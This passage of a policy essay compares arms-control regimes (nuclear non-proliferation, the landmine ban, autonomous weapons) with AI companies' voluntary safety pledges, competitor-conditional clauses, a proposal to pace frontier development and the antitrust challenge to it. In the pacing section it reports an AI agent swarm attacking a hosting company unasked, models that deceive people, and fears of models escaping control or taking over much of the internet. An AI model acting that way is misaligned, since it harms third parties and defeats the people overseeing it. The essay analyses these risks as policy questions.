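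Unlike the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, effective sanctions on North Korea would harm the country whose participation matters most, China. Russia has weakened the pressure further by expanding its military cooperation with North Korea and, in 2024, vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

Sanctions also have to hurt the leadership more than disarming would. North Korea's leaders seem to believe that the weapons guarantee their survival, and they can shift much of the harm from sanctions onto the population. State media said in June 2026 that the arsenal was an "irreversibly finalized matter". Sanctions have not changed North Korea's decision to keep its weapons. They may have slowed the programme, but nobody knows how many warheads the country would have built with free access to foreign money and equipment.

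### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

North Korea is an exception to a much better record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them.

Kennedy was describing a danger, and he may have overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb. Still, several states that had programmes or weapons gave them up:

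| State | How far it got | Main reasons it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | Early work and an attempt to buy a plant for separating plutonium | The United States threatened the alliance |
| Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Secret work towards a weapon | American pressure, helped by an informant inside the programme |
| South Africa, around 1990 | Six finished bombs | Less outside threat and an approaching change of government |
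| Iraq, 1991 | A large hidden enrichment programme | Defeat in war, then intrusive inspections |
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, 1990s | Soviet warheads on their territory | Money, diplomatic pressure and security assurances |
| Libya, 2003 | Centrifuge parts and a bomb design | Sanctions, secret talks and the interception of a shipment |

On a simple count, the NPT looks extremely effective. Five of today's nine nuclear states had tested a weapon before the treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Of the more than 180 states that joined as non-nuclear members, only North Korea has built nuclear weapons and still has them.

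But states chose whether to join. Those that most wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, and many that joined had no plans to build one, so the count exaggerates the treaty's effect. Membership also did not stop Iraq from hiding its enrichment programme from routine inspections, and the scale of the work came to light only after the 1991 war. The IAEA then adopted tougher methods and used them to examine North Korea's declaration.

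The treaty probably helps most by giving states information about one another. A country that can see its rivals are not building bombs has less reason to build its own. The treaty also gives inspectors a right to ask questions, so a refusal to answer raises suspicion, as North Korea's did. The Soviet Union's neighbours had no comparable way to check for germ weapons.

American alliances explain much of the nuclear restraint that the treaty cannot. South Korea has the industry to build a bomb and faces a hostile neighbour with dozens of them. Yet its defence minister said again in August 2026 that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons and would rely on deterrence with the United States. The United States still promises to defend South Korea with all its forces, including nuclear ones, and in 2023 the two countries set up a Nuclear Consultative Group to give Seoul more say in American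 planning. This protection reduces South Korea's need for a bomb, and losing it would be a severe penalty for building one.

That penalty works only on a state that depends on the country threatening it. In the 1970s, the United States could threaten to stop protecting South Korea, but it had no such protection to withdraw from North Korea. An AI company that depends on a careful country's investors and customers would be closer to South Korea's position, while a secret project run by a hostile government would be closer to North Korea's.

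Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a bomb, is hard to make, which gives other countries more time to respond. Making it takes reactors or large enrichment plants, which are expensive and fairly easy to see from above, as data centres full of AI chips might be. North Korea began building its own reactor in 1979, had it running in 1986 and tested a bomb twenty years later. The difficulty mattered a great deal for Libya, which had bought parts but struggled to make them work.

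The difficulty of making fissile material cannot explain the restraint of rich industrial countries. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and the engineers to use it, so its restraint must have more to do with American protection, domestic opinion and its treaty obligations. It is hard to tell how much each contributes, because the countries most able to build a bomb often also have the strongest alliances. Still, if fissile material were as easy to make as anthrax spores, inspectors would have far less to look for, and a country as poor as North Korea would not have needed decades to build a bomb.

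## Landmines and autonomous weapons: restraint the enemy does not share

Unlike North Korea and the Soviet Union, which broke their promises, Russia never promised to give up anti-personnel landmines. But its war in Ukraine has helped persuade five of its neighbours to leave the treaty banning them, which no country had left in more than 25 years. The five had been careful actors, and they followed the treaty's rules for leaving. They left because they thought the ban put them at a disadvantage against Russia, which had never accepted it.

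### A ban without the largest military powers

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or civilian, steps on it or comes close, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s governments tried to restrict these mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so the states that used mines most could block any strong limit.

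Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them. In October 1996, at the end of a conference of 50 states, he invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

Members of the Ottawa Convention promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or trade anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. Membership peaked at 166 in 2025, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the campaign that pushed for the ban. That was 84% of the countries the report counts. But the 31 that had not joined included the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas, so the members' share of the world's military strength was far smaller than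 their share of its countries.

Even so, 94 members have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of. Ninety-nine states had contaminated land in 1999, compared with at least 57 states and other areas in 2024.

### Did the ban influence countries outside it?

Casualty counts are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Recorded deaths and injuries fell from roughly 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, then rose again. The 2025 total was 6,929, the highest in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Half were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. But the totals include people hurt by other unexploded weapons, and they depend heavily on where wars are being fought and when refugees return home, so they would have changed a lot even without a treaty.

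Production and trade provide better evidence. Only 12 of the 31 countries outside the treaty are on ICBL-CMC's 2025 list of countries that make anti-personnel mines or have not ruled out making them. Just four of the 12 (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing them. Israel and Egypt are outside the treaty but not on the list.

The United States was also outside the treaty, which it had refused to join because it wanted mines for the Korean peninsula. Yet *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It produced no new ones, gave none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and led the world in paying for mine clearance.

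A ban could plausibly influence a country that hasn't joined it in several ways. Manufacturers have fewer customers when most countries have promised not to buy. Soldiers from a member state cannot help an ally lay mines, which makes joint operations awkward. Governments also seem to find it embarrassing to be accused of laying mines. Cambodia, a member, denied it when Thailand accused it of laying them on their border in 2025. A non-member that wants good relations with members has some reason to avoid such an accusation too.

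A sceptic would reply that the treaty mostly binds countries that would have been careful anyway. Costa Rica, which has no army, gave up nothing by joining. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and kept the right to use them in the one place where it expected to need them. India and Pakistan laid large numbers of mines along their border when they came close to war in 2001 and 2002. Myanmar's forces have used mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999.

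The sceptic is right about many members but not all of them. Finland has a land border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia and had long planned to defend it partly with mines. It joined the treaty in 2012 anyway and destroyed its stock. The treaty seems to have made keeping mines more expensive or more damaging to Finland's reputation, and this was enough to change the government's mind when it expected only a modest benefit from them. Finland's later decision to withdraw suggests that this was not enough once the expected benefit grew.

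American policy has changed too. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that removes geographic limits on mines and lets commanders decide where to use types designed to stop working after a time. The treaty bans these types as well. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports visual evidence that American forces may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, though these were anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover.

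### Five withdrawals and a suspension

Ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa mine-ban treaty in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

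The countries that left the landmine treaty gave similar reasons. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with Russia, which is outside the treaty, and that Finns had seen how Russia wages war. He promised that Finland would not use mines in peacetime.

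Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the number all the treaty's members have destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028.

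Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The campaign's 2026 report found that Ukraine was making and using anti-personnel mines, including some that it 3D-prints in plastic and drops from drones.

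Other members objected more strongly to the suspension than to the withdrawals. Switzerland announced a formal objection in October 2025, according to the Counter-IED Report. At their meeting that December, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had argued in July that countries seriously undermine humanitarian law if they follow such treaties in peacetime and abandon them when war threatens.

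The remaining members of the Mine Ban Treaty could do little more than object. They had no trade penalty like the one in the Montreal Protocol. Many of them are also military allies of the five countries that left, so punishing Finland or Poland would have weakened their own side against Russia. The treaty has gained one new member, Lebanon, which joined during a conflict and brought the total to 162.

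The rule against leaving in wartime was meant to keep the ban in force when armies would be most tempted to break it. But it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early, because once the invasion begins, the country must either stay in the treaty or violate it, as Ukraine found.

### When restraint becomes too expensive

A simple model shows how one outsider can have this effect. Let *p* be the chance of war with a country outside the ban, *B* the military benefit of having mines in that war, and *C* the cost of leaving, which includes the anger of other members, the price of new mines and the danger to the country's own civilians. A government stays in the treaty as long as

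$$p \times B < C$$

The table uses invented numbers, with *C* fixed at 10.

| Government's situation | *p* | *B* | *p* × *B* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the outsider, in quiet times | 2% | 100 | 2 | Stays |
| War seems more likely | 5% | 100 | 5 | Stays |
| Mines seem more useful | 2% | 300 | 6 | Stays |
| Both judgements change | 5% | 300 | 15 | Leaves |
| Far from the outsider, with mines seeming more useful | 0.1% | 300 | 0.3 | Stays |

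In this example, the two changes are enough only in combination. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably caused both. It made a further attack seem more likely, and it showed armies advancing on foot across open ground, where mines can slow them. The penalty for leaving may also have fallen, since governments that leave together share the criticism.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), supports much of this. It examines why Finland was first able to accept the ban and later abandoned it. It cites political changes in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. FOI also expects practical problems between Finland and Sweden, which have close military ties, because Sweden interprets the treaty strictly.

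Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty, so a threatening neighbour does not always lead a country to leave. Mines may be less valuable to Norway because that border is only about 200 kilometres long, but governments can also disagree about how useful mines are or differ in how much they care about harm to civilians.

The five countries were only 3% of the treaty's members. That share understates the damage, because the ban had become a real sacrifice for these five, while most other members have had little reason to reconsider it. The same shock also affected all five at once, and the probability formula for independent defections is most misleading in that situation. Some AI companies have tried to plan for a similar problem with conditional clauses that let them relax their controls if competitors do not keep similar ones.

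### Voluntary limits on autonomous weapons

A landmine is a crude weapon that attacks without a further human decision, since the victim sets it off. Autonomous weapons do this with sensors and software. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes them as systems that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. That person may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a human operator chooses every target.

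No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. States have mostly made voluntary promises instead. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI and autonomy. States that endorse it agree that they should test their systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch the systems off. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

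A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, says that more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's text in The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of endorsing countries in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45, including Ukraine, Pakistan and South Korea but not Russia, India or Israel. The declaration was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

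The text's 20 principles are fairly undemanding. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. States should also share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". A government can use that condition to withhold the details others would need to check its conduct.

Support is much broader for United Nations resolutions, which let governments say what they want without obliging them to give up a weapon. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

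Governments that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly worked through the CCW, the consensus forum where strong limits on mines had failed thirty years earlier. At a review conference of its 128 members in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said that some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported.

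The members compromised by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, since the talks had gone on for more than a decade without a mandate to draft anything, and any of the 128 members can still block the result in 2028.

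Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to be ready to start a process outside the consensus forum, as Axworthy did. About 100 countries might well sign the resulting treaty. The signatories could agree on what counts as human control, stop selling weapons that fall short of it, and put some pressure on their allies. If the history of landmines is a guide, a few non-members might also limit their use of autonomous weapons in places where autonomy gave them little advantage.

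But autonomy may have much greater military value than mines, and more of that value may depend on what the enemy does. If an army jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, a drone that must wait for approval has to give up its attack, while one that can choose its own target continues. A country that keeps a human in control could lose many more drones than an enemy that does not. In the model above, *B* would be high for every country that expects to fight such an enemy, including countries that sincerely dislike the weapon.

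Ukraine has broken the mine ban in its war with Russia, which is outside the treaty, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol on autonomous weapons. These positions can be consistent, because limits that Russia also kept would weaken Ukraine far less than limits Ukraine kept alone.

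### Checking a software setting

The mine ban has no permanent team of inspectors, but outsiders can learn a lot about compliance. Canada could count the 92,551 mines it destroyed in 1997. Mines in the ground and the injuries they cause remain as evidence, so a campaign group with researchers in many countries can publish a fairly good list every year of who has used mines.

An inspector may find nothing comparable in an autonomous weapon. Two drones could have the same camera, processor and vehicle-recognition software, yet one marks a possible target and waits for an operator to press a button, while the other attacks as soon as the software's confidence score is high enough. The difference could be one line in a settings file. An inspector who took both drones apart would find the same hardware, and one who also read the code could not be sure the army wouldn't load another version the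 next day.

Wreckage and video can show what a drone hit, but usually not whether a person approved the strike. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how much humans were involved in a particular attack. The best evidence would be the weapon's records, which the army that fired it controls and has good reasons to keep secret.

Even honest records can mislead. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each decision. The records would show that a human approved every strike, even though the operator may have done little more than press a button. A rule requiring human approval is easier to check than one requiring human judgement, but it is also much easier to satisfy without changing anything important.

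Outsiders could look for indirect signs. If drones keep hitting moving targets where jamming has cut every radio link, they are probably choosing those targets themselves. But some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that jamming does not affect, and others may only be following a target that an operator picked before the link failed. Tamper-resistant records would be stronger evidence, if states agreed to keep them and let others read them. The A Coruña text does not require either.

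Poor evidence about an enemy's weapons makes restraint harder, even for governments that prefer it. A government that cannot tell whether its enemy has removed the human approval step may assume the worst and remove its own. The enemy cannot check either, and can make the same assumption. Soviet leaders may similarly have believed that the Americans had never stopped making germ weapons.

A country can also abandon limits on autonomous weapons much faster than a ban on landmines. Finland announced in April 2025 that it would leave the mine ban, and it does not expect to begin production until 2028. Those three years give other countries time to negotiate or prepare. An army that already has drones with the necessary sensors and software could switch off human approval overnight, and its enemy might not learn of the change until it was attacked.

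## What AI companies promised, and what they do when rivals do not

An AI company can change its voluntary safety policy without notice, whereas Finland had to give six months' notice before leaving the mine ban treaty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said in their policies that they may do less if competitors are less careful. Each of these conditions is defensible on its own, but together they mean that one defector can lead other companies to loosen controls they would have preferred to keep.

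### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth a year later.

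In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was about 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

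A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights well, because the study gave credit only for what the public could see, and a company may prefer not to describe its security. Several of the 16 companies also don't build frontier models, so some of the pledges fit them poorly. But outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its promise to secure its weights, so a defector had little reason to fear discovery.

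The commitments made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, among them developers from China, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level. They agreed to publish their policies before the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline with a document marked as a draft.

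Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, so its promise to stop bound it only as far as its own policy did. Companies soon began to add qualifications to those policies.

### Clauses about what competitors do

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Over the next two and a half years, ordinary competition also became a reason for flexibility.

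| Policy | When the company may do less | Limits it sets on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer reaches a dangerous capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It will acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the policy "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | It leaves the decision open |
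| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can confirm this | It will announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It lacks a significant lead over its competitors | It will publish its safety goals and regular reports on risk |

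In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that tests had proved a poor way to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards without help from the rest of the industry.

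On a strict reading, this made Anthropic a defector, since it dropped a control it had promised to keep. It also took on new duties to publish what it knew about its risks, which gives outsiders more to check, but the pledge to pause would have mattered most in a race.

OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited, but its promise to stay more protective than the other developer requires little if that developer does almost nothing. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, and several careful companies scored 90 while one rival released a comparable model with a score of 20. Each careful company could drop to 21 and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to raise the overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement.

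The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk also holds better for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a weapon, like a buyer of dangerous DNA, needs only one careless supplier, so a second adds little risk. Misalignment is different because each company's model could escape control separately. If each unsafe project has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second project raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, almost as large an increase as the first. Five such projects raise it to 41%.

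The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how conditional choices can cascade through a group. Among five AI companies, for example, the first might drop its controls whatever the others do, the second once one rival has, the third once two have, and so on. All five would end up without controls, although four of them would have kept theirs if nobody else had moved. If the second company instead waited until two rivals had dropped their controls, the cascade would stop after the first company. A small difference in the wording of one clause can therefore determine whether a defection spreads.

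Conditional promises can also favour restraint. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's founding charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A market-leading developer quoted in Lawfare expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier also did so "in a verifiable manner". A promise like this gives rivals a reason to be careful only if they believe it and somebody can check that everyone has slowed down.

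### What makes cooperation likely

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019) set out when developers can be expected to keep such promises in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They name five factors that make cooperation more likely:

- Developers trust one another to cooperate.
- They all gain a lot if everyone does (shared upside).
- A developer that cooperates alone loses little (low exposure).
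- A developer that cheats while others cooperate gains little (low advantage).
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

With two developers, these factors fit into a single condition. Suppose a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. Let *R* be its payoff if both are careful, *P* if neither is, *S* if it alone is careful, and *T* if it alone is careless. Being careful is the better choice if

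$$pR + (1-p)S > pT + (1-p)P$$

If *R* is greater than *T*, and *P* is greater than *S*, this becomes

$$p > \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

The table starts from invented payoffs of *R* = 10, *T* = 8, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, and changes one payoff at a time.

| Change | Trust needed before caution pays |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| More shared upside: *R* rises to 14 | 25% |
| More exposure: *S* falls to −6 | 80% |
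| More advantage from cheating: *T* rises to 9 | 67% |
| Worse shared downside: *P* falls to 1 | 33% |
| Much more advantage from cheating: *T* rises to 11 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, a developer does better by being careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. Better communication will not help in that case, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by fining the careless developer.

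A conditional clause reduces the risk to a careful company, which no longer has to keep its safety controls while a rival overtakes it. But the clause also reduces trust, because rivals know the company may drop those controls. It helps overall only if the first effect is larger. Outside verification, if it works, avoids this drawback by giving each company better grounds for trusting the others.

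*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, by The Anh Han and colleagues (2021), models punishment among developers racing for a prize. Those who skip precautions move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Before racing, developers can make a binding commitment to act safely. Developers copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

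A developer that commits may break its word, keep it, or keep it and also accept a loss to punish a partner that breaks its word. A developer outside the agreement can race safely or unsafely, and nobody punishes it for being unsafe, since it made no promise.

Punishment by peers is vulnerable to free riding. A developer that keeps its commitment but never punishes violators benefits from the agreement being kept without helping to enforce it. It therefore does slightly better than the punishers, and others copy it. If punishers become rare enough, developers again gain by breaking the commitment. An institution that does the punishing and spreads the burden across its members removes this chance to free ride.

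The commitments help most when everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but each is tempted to race. If the risk of disaster is very high, developers are careful anyway. If it is low, moving fast benefits society. A blanket penalty on risk-taking would then do harm, whereas a voluntary agreement leaves developers free not to commit. Han and colleagues find that commitments backed by sanctions lead to socially beneficial outcomes in all these situations.

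That is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the sanctions. If breaking a pledge is worth $20 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, a company that cares only about money will keep its word only if the penalty exceeds $80 million. The disaster in the model also wipes out the careless developer's own gains, while an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Companies also need a reason to join. If committed developers stayed careful whatever outsiders did, a company that wanted to race could refuse to sign.

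### Amodei's plan for pacing

In July 2026, high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They were describing what Askell and colleagues call high exposure, since any company that slowed down alone expected to lose its place.

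Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons why the industry should slow the rate at which its models improve. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

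"Pacing", as he uses the word, lets companies keep training models but asks them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, with outsiders confirming that they have. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

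His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
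3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is meant to make the second possible. If evaluators can confirm that a rival has slowed down, a careful company has less reason to suspect it of cheating. But evaluators can check only the companies that give them access.

Amodei accepts this limit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that the best way to pace development is to regulate all US frontier companies, because regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, since laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. So his plan uses voluntary standards mainly to let willing companies begin, and relies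 on governments to deal with defectors.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the day the essay appeared. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege an illegal agreement that would give consumers less for their money, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that antitrust law does not let rivals agree among themselves that competing has become too dangerous, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

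The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement in one of two ways:

- If the court sees a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output, the agreement is illegal without any inquiry into its effects, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it.
- If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

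The legal risk therefore depends on a deal's wording and structure. A promise to slow down together is much riskier for the companies than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each free to set its own timetable. But joint research does not solve the problem the employees described, because each company would still fear that its rivals were going faster. An existing law on joint research also protects companies only partly. The first step of Amodei's plan is safer, since a company can admit evaluators without making any agreement with its competitors.

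The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and a public essay followed by friendly replies may not be enough. They also cite the July statement as a sign that coordination began earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the AI labs signed it, but in Huamani's account the signatories were employees, whose views do not commit their companies.

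The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private deals. The plaintiffs want each company held responsible for its own conduct. That is reasonable, but a company that expects a careless rival to overtake it may gain little from being free to slow down alone.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI could start building public confidence in its safety without waiting for an exemption or new laws. They may both be right, because they seem to have had different steps in mind. OpenAI can invite evaluators without a waiver, but it would take a considerable risk by agreeing with Google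 to cap the computing power used in training.

An earlier Lawfare article suggests that, without new legislation, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would make companies less afraid of the government. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and a joint slowdown is harder to defend than research.

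Antitrust law also makes it harder for companies to punish a defector. If several careful companies jointly refused to sell computing power or services to a careless one, their refusal could count as a group boycott, which can be illegal. In the model by Han and colleagues, peers or an institution can punish a developer that breaks its commitment. American AI companies would be much safer leaving punishment to an institution with legal authority, but they do not yet have one.

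### The cartel charge, and who judges whom

Some critics suspect that the companies would benefit too much from a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in limits that keep everyone roughly where they are. The American Conservative goes further and calls the plan a cartel, arguing that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors.

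Rules aimed only at frontier companies would leave most start-ups alone, which answers part of this complaint. But they would apply to a start-up as soon as it caught up, when it threatened the leaders most. Amodei's motives also don't determine whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a slowdown that the rest of the world needs too. His interest is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, and Karpf wants Amodei to have less power.

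The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It says METR takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky, who in 2022 described the hope of containing incautious developers, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties deserve disclosure, though they do not show that METR has been lenient with Anthropic.

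According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for evaluation. The magazine claims instead that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Even under the arrangement Anthropic describes, Accenture has a strong reason to stay on good terms with its partner. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for paying evaluators and no standard for what they should see.

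The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* asks, among other questions, how evaluators are chosen. It objects to any standard-setting body that the companies run, arguing that businesses that profit from AI should not be the only ones to decide how much risk society accepts. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily made a similar complaint, calling the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

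The conditional clauses raise the same difficulty, because OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, and the rival may sincerely disagree. Two companies could each conclude that the other is the careless one and relax their own controls in response. A neutral judge with access to both companies could settle the dispute, but only if both accepted its judgement.

### The Accord of September 2026

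On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document describes four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, including whether they might hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
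- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

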